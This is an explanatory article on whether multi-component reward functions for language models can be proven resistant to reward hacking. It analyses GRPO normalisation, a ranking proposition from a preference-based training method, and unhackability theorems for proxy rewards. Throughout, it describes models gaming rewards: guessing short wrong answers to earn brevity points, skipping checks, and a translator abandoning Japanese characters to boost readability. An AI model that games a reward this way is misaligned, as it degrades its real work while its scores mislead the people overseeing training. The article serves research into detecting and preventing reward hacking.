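# Can multi-dimensional reward functions be proven resistant to reward hacking?

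## What would it mean to prove that a reward cannot be hacked?

Reward hacking is a failure in reinforcement learning in which a system's score goes up while its work gets worse. During training, a reward function turns the system's behaviour into a number, and an optimiser makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models now often combine several scores into that number, such as scores for correctness, brevity and safety. Some researchers claim to have proved that this kind of reward resists hacking, but they differ widely in what they mean by that.

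In a simple case from *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems and gave it one point for a correct final answer and one point for a response of fewer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). One problem asks for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. A copy of the model trained only on correctness works out the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. The copy trained on the sum of the two rewards replies in 8 tokens that the answer is 1.

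A designer could sensibly want both rewards. On this problem the two responses tie, because the long one earns the point for correctness but just misses the one for brevity, and the short one earns only the point for brevity. But the model can be brief whenever it tries and is right only some of the time, so over many problems it earns more by giving short guesses.

### Components, policies and the two rewards

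A policy is the rule, possibly random, that a system uses to choose its actions. A language model is itself a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. A policy's expected return, J, is the average total reward it earns. Each separate score is a component of the reward, also called a channel, axis, dimension or objective. An aggregation rule combines the components into a single number, the aggregate reward, which is the only feedback the optimiser receives.

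The most common aggregation rule is a weighted sum. Suppose one policy works problems through, gets 60% of them right and stays under the length limit on 30%. Another policy guesses, gets 10% right and always stays under the limit. With a weight of one half on each component, working through has an expected return of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, and guessing has 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, so an optimiser will pick guessing. This is single-component exploitation, in which one component rises while the others fall, and the aggregate reward goes up although the result is worse. If the designer puts 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on brevity, working through has the higher return, at 0.51 against 0.37.

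"Worse" is judged against the true reward, meaning what the designer actually wants. Usually nobody can compute the true reward during training, so the optimiser works on a proxy reward instead. When the reward has several components, the proxy is the aggregate reward. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how this happens in language models. Early in training, a high proxy score goes together with real quality. Harder optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of response that were rare in the data behind the proxy, where a high score is no longer a reliable sign of quality.

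### How GRPO turns scores into training

Much of the work on multi-component rewards for language models uses the training method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same prompt several times, and the reward function scores each answer. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score and usually divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's group-relative advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

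Four responses with aggregate rewards of 0.15, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.85 have an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so their advantages are −1.4, −0.2, +0.2 and +1.4. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact values depend on conventions. Dividing by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation would shrink the advantages to about ±1.21 and ±0.17, but their signs would stay the same.

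Two properties of this calculation matter for any proof about it. First, the advantages in a group always sum to zero, so unless all the scores are equal, some response gets a positive advantage, even if all four are bad. Second, dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. If the responses total 0 and 1 points, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If they total 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better response now satisfies both criteria instead of one.

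Liu and colleagues therefore normalise each component within the group before adding them up, which in their example doubles the advantage for the response that satisfies both. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) similarly compute a separate advantage for each component and then take a weighted sum. One of the proofs below concerns that weighted sum.

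### Five guarantees under one name

"Non-hackable" has no settled meaning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses the term for rewards given to a model that states its confidence c in each answer. Let f(c) be the reward if the answer is right and g(c) the reward if it is wrong. The paper's condition includes f′(c) = (c − 1)h(c) and g′(c) = c·h(c), for some function h that is never positive. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward changes with c at the rate h(c)(c − p). This rate is never negative when c < p and never positive when c > p, so the model cannot get a higher expected reward by stating a confidence other than p. The result covers only the stated confidence in a single answer and does not rule out the model gaming another part of the reward.

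For rewards with several components, the claims that pass for non-hackability come in five kinds.

| Guarantee | What it states | What it ranges over | Is the true reward in the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The aggregate puts a given single-component exploiter below a balanced response | One prompt, one group of responses, two given policies | No |
| Unhackability | No change of policy that raises the proxy's expected return lowers the true one | Every pair of policies in a policy set | Yes |
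| Reference | The optimised policy is no worse than a known policy | The optimised policy and one fixed reference policy | Yes |
| Bounded loss | The shortfall in true reward stays below a stated amount | All policies or procedures that meet a condition, such as a limit on the proxy's error | Yes |
| Convergence | Training ends in the wanted behaviour | The starting points of one training process | Not necessarily |

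Umer and colleagues prove a ranking guarantee for two policies, compared on one prompt and one group of responses. The exploiting policy has a higher advantage than the balanced policy on one reward component and a lower advantage on all the others. If its weighted losses add up to more than its weighted gain, its aggregate advantage is also lower, and training moves away from it. The guarantee does not involve the true reward, so readers must judge for themselves whether the balanced policy is better. The condition on losses and gains must also hold separately for each exploiting policy.

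Unhackability is a much stronger condition. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return of one and lowers that of the other. Whether a pair is hackable depends on the policy set, meaning the policies that the guarantee is meant to cover. In the paper's example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is truly worth one point, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. As long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, this proxy is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

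With the same two reward functions, the proxy becomes hackable if the set of policies is expanded to let the robot act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the attic and the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time. The proxy return is 1.5 and the true return is 2.5. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 60% of the time, the proxy return rises to 1.6 and the true return falls to 1.6. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the general results and corrects one of them. No interesting unhackable proxy exists on sufficiently large policy sets, but one always exists on finite sets under a mild condition.

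A ranking guarantee can hold even when unhackability fails, as the earlier mathematics problems can show. The weights are still 0.7 and 0.3, and the true reward is correctness alone. A third policy, which skips checking its work, answers 50% of the problems correctly and gives short answers to 80%.

| Policy | Share correct | Share short | Aggregate return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works problems through | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
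| Guesses | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Skips the checking | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Compared with working through the problem, guessing loses 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 on correctness and gains only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on brevity. The aggregate therefore ranks guessing lower, and the ranking guarantee holds for that exploit. Skipping the checks loses 0.07 and gains 0.15. An optimiser that switches from working through the problem to skipping the checks raises the proxy from 0.51 to 0.59 and lowers the true reward from 0.60 to 0.50, so this pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. Even if the designer cares a little about brevity, and the true reward weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the same switch lowers the true reward from 0.57 to 0.53. Skipping the checks is a milder exploit than guessing and is also harder to notice.

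A weaker requirement than unhackability is that training should not lower the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this requirement. It compares the optimised policy with a reference policy, which it calls the base policy. For a language model, this is usually the model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on what the reference policy does, and hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the proxy and true reward are an unhackable pair, this cannot happen when both policies are in the policy set and the optimised one has the higher proxy return. The converse does not hold, because the weaker requirement only covers comparisons with the reference policy, while unhackability covers every pair of policies in the set.

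The strength of the guarantee depends on the choice of reference. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, the model trained on correctness plus brevity solved 22.0% of held-out problems within four attempts, compared with 7.6% for the model before training and 63.4% for a model trained on correctness alone. If the true reward is the share of problems solved and the reference is the model before training, that run beats its reference and does not count as hacking, even though it misses most of the attainable improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately accept this kind of result, arguing that mediocre results from an imperfect proxy are not necessarily hacking and that a definition needs a threshold.

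Other results allow some loss of true reward but limit its size. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward relative to the reference policy. If the bound is positive, the policy has provably improved, and if it is negative, it still limits the loss. They state explicitly that the bound does not guarantee an improvement.

A high proxy score does not bound the regret, which is the shortfall in true reward against a comparison policy. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, is an example. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) reports that the response it keeps matches or beats a fresh response on the proxy with probability n/(n + 1), which is 99% for n = 99. But the regret can grow with the square root of n if the proxy has errors. The paper studies a privacy-preserving variant and proves that the average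 proxy error of the chosen response approaches a finite limit as n grows, whereas for ordinary best-of-n sampling it grows without bound. The proof assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution under the base policy, so it does not guarantee this limit if they don't.

All four guarantees so far compare policies or responses, regardless of how training moves between them. A convergence guarantee covers the training process itself. Li and colleagues prove convergence for an aggregation rule that rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. Their model has one prompt, two yes-or-no reward components and three actions: one that is useless, one that always scores on brevity, and one that pursues correctness and sometimes succeeds. If all three actions start with nonzero probability, GRPO drives the probability of the third to one. The proof follows the average update at each step and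 leaves out the random noise of an actual training run.

The theorem also doesn't include a true reward. Li and colleagues choose correctness as the primary component beforehand, and whether training converges on the action the designer wants depends on that choice. Suppose no response can be both short and correct, the designer's true reward is 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for brevity, and the problems are so hard that the correctness-seeking action succeeds 30% of the time. Pursuing correctness then earns an average true reward of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while pursuing brevity earns 0.30. Training would still converge on correctness, as the theorem states, even though brevity earns more true reward.

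## What does a proof against single-component exploitation show?

Umer and colleagues title their ranking guarantee, Proposition 2, "Multi-dimensional structure rejects single-axis hacking". The algebraic proof is short and correct. But the proposition assumes an inequality between the exploiter's gains and losses, so its usefulness depends on how often that inequality holds during training.

### From pairwise preferences to one number

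The training method, General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), takes its components from a learned model of human preferences. The usual preference model, Bradley–Terry, gives each response a single score, and the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. It therefore can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) introduced the General Preference Model (GPM) to allow for cycles. The GPM converts each response into 2k numbers and treats them as k points, each in its own plane, or subspace.

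Within a subspace, each response is a point, and the score of one response against another is r × q × sin θ, where r and q are their distances from the origin and θ is the angle from the second point to the first. Swapping the responses flips the sign. Three responses at distance 1 from the origin, spaced 120 degrees apart, form a cycle in which each beats the next by 0.87. The model learns the subspaces from preference data, without anyone assigning them to named qualities beforehand. Umer and colleagues use three subspaces, which they describe as roughly contrasting helpfulness with verbosity, factual accuracy with fluency, and safety with directness.

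For each prompt, the policy being trained writes eight responses, and a frozen GPM compares every pair. GPRL then computes the advantages in three steps:

1. In each subspace, it averages a response's scores against the other seven.
2. It normalises that average within the group, as GRPO does with a reward, which gives the response's advantage on that component.
3. It multiplies each component's advantage by a weight, λ, and adds them up.

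The total is the aggregate advantage, which the method uses in the same kind of update as GRPO. The weights can vary with the prompt, but they all equal 1 in the paper's runs.

The first step removes the cycles. In the example above, each response beats one rival by 0.87 and loses to the other by 0.87, so all three average zero. After that, each response has one number per component, as with any other multi-component reward.

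### The proposition and its proof

The proposition compares a balanced response with an exploiter in the same group that is ahead on one component and behind on all the others. Let H be the exploiter's weighted gain on the one component and D the sum of its weighted losses on the others. If D > H, the exploiter has a lower aggregate advantage than the balanced response.

To prove it, subtract the balanced response's aggregate advantage from the exploiter's. Both are weighted sums, so the difference splits by component into

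aggregate advantage of the exploiter − aggregate advantage of the balanced response = H − D.

If D is greater than H, the difference is negative, which completes the proof.

The same equation also implies that if the exploiter has the lower aggregate advantage, so that H − D is negative, then D is greater than H. Umer and colleagues call their inequality a sufficient condition, but it is also necessary, because the assumption and the conclusion are the same inequality in two notations. The proposition therefore describes which exploits the rule rejects but doesn't show that any particular exploit is among them.

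Suppose there are three components, each with a weight of 1, and the exploiter loses 0.5 on each of two, for a total loss of D = 1.0. If it gains 0.8 on the third, its aggregate advantage is 0.2 below the balanced response's, and the rule rejects it. If it gains 1.2, its advantage is 0.2 above the balanced response's, and training favours it. The proposition is true for both single-component exploits, but its condition fails for the second, so it doesn't rule that one out.

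Even a rejected exploit can become more common. In the first case, the balanced response might have an aggregate advantage of +0.5 and the exploiter +0.3. Because both advantages are positive, the update makes both responses more likely at the expense of others in the group. The inequality only guarantees that the update reinforces the balanced response more strongly.

The guarantee does not involve the true reward, so "exploiter" and "balanced" only describe patterns of advantages. A response that corrects a serious factual error but is less fluent and direct can have the same pattern as an exploiter. If it gained 0.8 on accuracy and lost 0.5 each on fluency and directness, the rule would reject it too, even if the designer would much prefer it.

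### The contrast with scalar rewards

Umer and colleagues argue that the proposition formally separates GPRL from GRPO with a scalar reward (a single number). Within a group, the GRPO advantage always rises with the reward, so an exploiter with a higher scalar reward than the balanced response also gets a higher advantage, regardless of its effect on other qualities.

This is correct, but it assumes a scalar reward that already scores the exploiter above the balanced response, while the proposition assumes components whose weighted sum already scores the balanced response higher. These opposite assumptions lead to the opposite conclusions, regardless of the number of components.

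An ordinary weighted sum of component rewards is also a scalar, and a matching inequality applies to it. The exploiter scores lower exactly when the weighted losses exceed the weighted gain. This is why guessing scored lower under the weighted sum in the earlier mathematics example, without any separate normalisation.

The aggregate advantage in GPRL is a single number per response. Within a group, dividing a component by its standard deviation σ and multiplying by λ gives the raw score a weight of λ/σ, apart from a constant that is the same for all responses. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) similarly describes the normalisation in GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, as "a form of implicit reward weighting".

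Separate normalisation makes these implicit weights vary from group to group, depending on how widely the scores spread. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves one consequence. If GRPO adds up the rewards first, it cannot distinguish two responses with the same total, but if it normalises each reward first, it generally can. Suppose one response is a point ahead on correctness and another is a point ahead on brevity. A plain sum ties them, but separate normalisation favours the more correct one if the group varies less on correctness than on brevity. Responses can still tie if their normalised scores have the same total.

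Umer and colleagues have a stronger argument against a learned Bradley–Terry model. Such a model outputs a single number, so if it overrates long answers, a developer has no separate weight on length to lower. A GPM with a subspace that tracks length would have such a weight.

A more flexible preference model can also be easier to exploit. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) illustrates this with a toy case in which people's preferences follow a single score. With K responses, the upper bound on error is larger by a factor of order √K for an estimator that learns each pair separately than for one that pools the comparisons. The larger bound allows more error that an optimiser could exploit. The √K factor need not apply to GPM, which also shares information between pairs by giving each response one set of coordinates.

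### What normalisation guarantees

Umer and colleagues say that normalisation makes D > H likely to hold, because it limits how much one component can contribute. If the standard deviation uses the population formula, the normalised scores on a component in a group of G responses average zero and their squares add up to G. So any two of these scores, a and b, satisfy a² + b² ≤ G. Since (a − b)² is never more than 2(a² + b²), the two scores can differ by at most √(2G).

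For GPRL's groups of eight, the cap is 4. A group reaches it when one response scores +2, another scores −2 and the other six score 0. (If the standard deviation divides by seven instead of eight, the cap is about 3.74.)

With all weights equal to 1, H can therefore never exceed 4, so the rule rejects every exploiter whose losses add up to more than 4. With three components, such an exploiter loses an average of more than two standard deviations across the other two. For smaller losses, the cap alone doesn't determine which response wins.

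Normalisation also does not limit how far a component's score can fall. The same raw loss counts for less when the scores of the other responses in the group are more spread out, and in a weighted sum a large enough gain in one component can offset any loss in another. This is one reason some designers prefer the minimum or the product of the components.

Normalisation can even make the rule prefer an exploit that a plain sum would reject. Here is a group of eight with three components, each with a weight of 1:

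| Response | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | +0.007 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Balanced response | −0.001 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Three weaker responses | −0.001 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Three stronger responses | −0.001 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0026 | 0.132 | 0.132 |

On the raw scores, the exploiter gains 0.008 and loses 0.2, so a plain sum ranks it well below the balanced response. But the group barely varies on component 1, and dividing by its tiny standard deviation turns the gain into 3.02. The two losses become 0.76 each, or 1.51 together, so the normalised rule puts the exploiter 1.51 ahead. Normalisation may have caused a related problem in Umer and colleagues' own results, which became slightly worse when they used six subspaces instead of three. They suspect the extra subspaces picked up noise, which the normalisation then amplified.

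*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that separate normalisation evens out the influence of the components, measured by each component's correlation with the aggregate advantage in the limit of very large groups. Suppose two components are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Under plain GRPO, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the second almost completely determines what the model learns. With separate normalisation, both correlations are 0.71, and for K uncorrelated components each is 1/√K. Separate normalisation also keeps the ranking of responses the same if a component's scale changes, for example from 0–1 to 0–100.

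Overlapping components still have more influence. Suppose the first two of three components have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and none with the third. By Ichihara and colleagues' formula, the first two each have a correlation of 0.84 with the aggregate advantage, and the third only 0.47.

Evening out the rewards' influence can stop a real exploit. Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Plain GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The model trained this way learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. When each reward was normalised separately, readability rose to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. A GPT-4o mini judge preferred the resulting model's translations to those of the untrained model 68.8%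 of the time, compared with 35.6% for plain GRPO.

Giving components equal influence does not always help, though. Li and colleagues found that rules treating two components symmetrically can drift towards the easier one during training.

### The inequality as a design target

The strongest argument for the proposition is that it gives the rest of the method a target. Umer and colleagues call the inequality the "design foundation" of a controller that changes the weights during training. If an exploit succeeds because one component is weighted too heavily, lowering that weight can restore D > H.

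The controller tracks each component's share of the variance between responses rather than measuring H and D directly. It uses the scores before normalisation, on the theory that variance concentrates on a component when the policy starts to exploit it. Umer and colleagues define drift as the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, between the current shares and those at the start of training. The controller acts when drift exceeds 0.2. If three components start with equal shares, one of them has to reach about 64% to trigger the controller, assuming the other two split the rest equally.

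At that point, with the paper's settings, the controller's first adjustment multiplies the growing component's weight by about 0.63 and the other two weights by about 1.19. It also increases the penalty for moving away from the reference policy by 50%. These adjustments repeat while the drift stays above the threshold and fade out once it falls below.

In the earlier example, the exploiter gained 1.2 and lost 0.5 twice, for a net gain of 0.2. With the adjusted weights, the gain is worth about 0.75 and the losses total about 1.19, so the rule rejects the exploiter. The controller can thus enforce the inequality in a case where equal weights do not.

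This only works if the variance shares reveal the exploit. In the table above, component 1 accounts for about 0.02% of the variance, although the exploiter wins because of it. If its share was that small from the start, there is no drift and the controller does nothing. If its share fell from a third, the drift exceeds the threshold, but the controller then raises the weight of component 1, because a shrinking share counts as neglect in its formula. The exploit is also hidden if every response in a group exploits a component to the same degree, because that component then has no variance within the group.

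A rising share can also be harmless. Umer and colleagues point out that useful training concentrates variance on whatever quality the prompts reward. When they lowered the threshold to 0.05, the controller intervened too early and performance was slightly worse than with no controller. They also don't guarantee that the controller converges, and they warn that poor settings could make it oscillate.

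### What the experiments measured

Umer and colleagues ran their main experiments on one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and evaluated it mostly on AlpacaEval 2.0. In this benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The judge tends to favour longer answers, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a correction. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's preferences partly from the difference in length, then computes the win rate as if that difference were zero.

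After three epochs (passes through the training prompts), GPRL reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51%. GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on the same preference data, reached 41.92%. Zhang and colleagues report 23.07% for the model before either kind of training. GPRL also scored higher on three other benchmarks, including MT-Bench (8.33 out of 10, against 7.69).

Most of this advantage seems to come from having several components. With a single subspace (k = 1), GPRL reduces to GRPO with a scalar reward, and its win rate was 44.21%, 12.3 points below the full method. Part of that gap is due to the controller, which never acts when k = 1 because a single component always has 100% of the variance. With three subspaces and no controller, the win rate was 52.84%, still 8.6 points above the single-subspace version.

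Using one mean and standard deviation for all three components, instead of normalising each separately, lowered performance by about 4 points and made the answers about 30% longer. This is evidence that separate normalisation helped in practice, but the proposition can't explain why, since the same algebra applies to shared normalisation.

The controller mattered more as training went on. The table gives the length-controlled win rates, in per cent, for two sizes of preference model:

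| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | On | 49.83 | 53.96 | 56.51 | 56.84 | 56.47 |
| 8 billion parameters | Off | 49.74 | 55.92 | 52.84 | 51.46 | 47.82 |
| 2 billion parameters | On | 45.62 | 48.93 | 51.08 | 50.81 | 50.18 |
| 2 billion parameters | Off | 45.39 | 48.62 | 47.13 | 43.85 | 39.27 |

With the larger preference model, the controller added 3.7 points at epoch 3 and 8.7 at epoch 5. The runs without it improved and then declined, so having three separately normalised reward components was not enough to prevent the decline. At epoch 2, however, the larger model did better without the controller, and stopping there would have given 55.92%, less than a point below the best result with the controller.

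It is also unclear how the controller produced its benefit at epoch 3. In the run without it, drift at the end of that epoch was 0.11, well below the 0.2 threshold. Drift may have crossed the threshold earlier and then fallen, but the tables give only final values. They also don't show how often D > H held, which would be the most direct test of whether the method meets its target.

All these win rates depend on a language model's judgement, and the length correction is imperfect. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or verbose, its corrected win rate still ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), length instructions alone moved a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model between 23% and 29%. Effects of that size could be as large as the controller's benefit at epoch 3, but they are less likely to explain all of GPRL's 14.6-point lead over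 GRPO. GPRL's answers were also about 15% shorter than GRPO's, and asking for concise answers lowered the corrected score of every model Dubois and colleagues list. Without the correction, GPRL's lead shrinks to 7.8 points (48.33% against 40.51%).

Umer and colleagues list as limitations their use of one base model, one source of preference data and one set of training prompts. They did try GPRL on three other base models, but they did not run GRPO on those models for comparison. They also acknowledge that GPRL inherits the faults of its preference model. If no subspace represents a quality that people care about, GPRL cannot recover it, and if the preference model is biased, normalisation can amplify the bias.

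## When can a proxy never mislead an optimiser?

Unhackability covers every change of policy in the policy set, whereas the inequality D > H concerns one exploiter at a time. Skalse and colleagues found that unhackable proxies almost never exist on large policy sets, unless the proxy ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

### Trivial, equivalent and hackable pairs

In symbols, two reward functions with expected returns J₁ and J₂ are hackable on a policy set if it contains policies π and π′ such that

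J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A change that raises one return and leaves the other where it was doesn't count.

Some pairs of reward functions are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A trivial reward gives every policy in the set the same return, so it never reverses a comparison, but it can't guide training. Equivalent rewards put the policies in the same order, so they are also unhackable, but a designer who could write down an equivalent proxy would already know how the true reward ranks the policies. Skalse and colleagues therefore ask whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

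The cleaning robot from earlier shows that there are. Its true reward for the attic, bedroom and kitchen is [1, 1, 1], and the proxy that ignores the kitchen is [1, 1, 0]. The table compares that proxy with one that counts only the attic, [1, 0, 0]. For each proxy return, it lists the possible true returns if the robot doesn't act at random.

| Proxy return | True return, proxy [1, 1, 0] | True return, proxy [1, 0, 0] |
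|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | (not possible) |

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is still safe, but [1, 0, 0] is not. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2.

A proxy can also be safe if it gets the values slightly wrong. Suppose the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy just counts clean rooms. Any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 and no single room is worth more than 2, so counting is safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, a robot that switches from the kitchen to the other two rooms raises the proxy from 1 to 2 and lowers the true return from 3 to 2.5. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for which details a designer can leave out. In general, the designer has to compare every set of rooms with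 every other.

### Why large policy sets leave no room

The proxy [1, 1, 0] stops being safe once the robot can act at random, as an earlier example showed. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. If a policy set contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set are equivalent on it. A policy is a list of action probabilities, and a policy set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy whose probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

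The paper's abstract gives a shorter version for the set of all stochastic policies, in which two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This leaves out the case where the two rewards are equivalent, so taken literally, it would make any non-constant true reward hackable with respect to itself.

The proof uses visit counts. The visit count of an action in a state is the expected number of times a policy takes the action there, with each step weighted γ times as much as the one before. If γ = 0.5 and a policy takes the same action in the same state at every step, the count is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The expected return is the sum of each visit count times the reward for that action in that state, so it is linear in the visit counts.

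Linearity gives the problem a simple geometry. Treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. For any one reward, the points with equal returns form a flat surface, and the return changes at a constant rate as one moves away from it. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Take a policy inside the open set, and draw the surface of equal return through it for each of the two rewards.
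2. If the surfaces differ, they cross. Between them lies a wedge in which one return is higher than at the starting point and the other is lower. Small changes in the action probabilities reach every nearby point in the space of possible visit counts, so some policy lies in the wedge, and the pair is hackable.
3. If the surfaces coincide, the two rewards agree on which policies tie. Because both returns are linear, this agreement extends to the whole policy set. The rewards then rank policies either in the same order, which makes them equivalent, or in opposite orders, which makes them hackable.

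*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same theorem using gradients instead. The gradient of a return at a given policy is the direction in which that return rises fastest. Unless the gradients of the two returns point the same way, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. If they point the same way throughout an open set of policies, the two returns must rank all policies in the same order.

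Skalse and colleagues considered two ways to exclude policies that training would never produce. One keeps only policies whose return is within some margin ε of the best, and the other keeps only nearly deterministic policies, such as those that choose some action with at least 99% probability in every state. The theorem still applies to both sets because each contains open sets. It also applies to the set of all policies close to a reference policy, provided the reference gives every action some probability.

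Theorem 1 assumes a finite number of states and actions. It also requires the set of policies to contain an open set, so it doesn't strictly apply to language models. A language model's state is the text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token openings, and choosing the third token involves about 125 trillion free probabilities. A network with a few billion weights can't vary all of these independently, so the policies it can represent contain no open set of the full policy space.

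### Only proportional weights are safe

A version of the argument needs far fewer dimensions when rewards are built from components. Suppose the true reward and the proxy are weighted sums of the same components, with different weights. Both returns then depend only on the policy's expected return on each component, so the relevant space has one dimension per component. With three components, the network only has to be able to vary three expected returns independently, which a large network almost certainly can.

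If the achievable component returns fill an open region, the proxy and the true reward are unhackable only if the proxy weights are a positive multiple of the true weights (leaving aside weights that are all zero). Take true weights of (1, 1) and proxy weights of (2, 1), and consider a change of policy that raises the first component by 1 and lowers the second by 1.5:

- The proxy changes by 2 × 1 − 1 × 1.5 = +0.5.
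- The true reward changes by 1 × 1 − 1 × 1.5 = −0.5.

Raising the first component by only 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.015 has the same effect on a smaller scale, so an open region of any size is enough.

For other weights, we can find a harmful direction by scaling both lists of weights to length 1 and subtracting the true weights from the proxy weights. Here that gives (0.894, 0.447) − (0.707, 0.707) = (0.187, −0.260). Moving in this direction raises the proxy by 0.11 and lowers the true reward by 0.07. This method works whenever the two lists point in different directions.

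Weights can be thought of as exchange rates. With proxy weights of (2, 1), the proxy rises if the policy gives up less than 2 points on the second component to gain 1 point on the first, but the true reward falls if the policy gives up more than 1. Any trade between those limits is a hack. The same reasoning explains why skipping the checks was a successful exploit in the earlier mathematics example. With proxy weights of 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on brevity, the policy can lose up to 0.43 points of correctness per point of brevity before the proxy falls. With true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the limit is 0.11. Skipping the checks loses 0.10 of correctness and gains 0.50 of brevity, a loss of 0.20 per point, so it raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

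The condition about an open region is hard to avoid. If the system can choose at random between policies at the start, the achievable returns on two components form a convex shape, which either has some area or is a line segment or single point. On a segment where both components rise together, any positive weights give the same ranking, but the designer could then have dropped one of the components without changing it.

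All this assumes that the components capture everything in the true reward. If the true reward depends on a quality that none of them measures, that quality has a proxy weight of zero and a nonzero true weight, so the two sets of weights can't be proportional.

### Finite policy sets

When the set of policies is finite, however, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, according to Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues. We can find one by continuously changing the true reward into its negative. This reverses every strict comparison between policies, and each comparison must pass through a tie before it reverses. The reward at the first tie gives equal value to at least two policies that the true reward ranked differently, but it hasn't reversed any comparison.

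This only works if the path avoids trivial rewards. Skalse and colleagues required the set to contain two policies with different visit counts, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the theorem still fails if all the visit counts lie on a single line. For example, suppose a system has one state and two actions, and three policies choose the first action with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The return rises with that probability if the first action has a higher reward than the second, and falls if it has a lower one. Every reward therefore ranks the policies in one order, the reverse order, or all equal, so no interesting proxy exists. The visit counts of any two policies lie on a line, so the original theorem fails for every set of two. The corrected version requires that the visit counts not be collinear, which is true of most larger sets.

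Skalse and colleagues also define a stricter relation, simplification. A simplification of the true reward ties at least one pair of policies that the true reward ranks differently, keeps every existing tie and reverses no comparison. For example, counting rooms is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2]. The proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward [1, 1, 1] are an unhackable pair, but the proxy is not a simplification because it breaks the true reward's tie between the attic alone and the kitchen alone.

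A system with two states, A and B, shows how little a reward function can sometimes be simplified without misleading an optimiser. The system is equally likely to start in either state, can stay or move at every step, and has a discount factor of 0.5. Suppose the true reward is 0 for staying in A, 3 for moving from A to B, 2 for moving from B to A, and 1.2 for staying in B. The proxy is the same except that the reward for staying in B is 1.

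| Deterministic policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | 1.0 | 1 |
| Never move | 1.2 | 1 |
| Settle in B | 3.3 | 3 |
| Always move | 5.0 | 5 |

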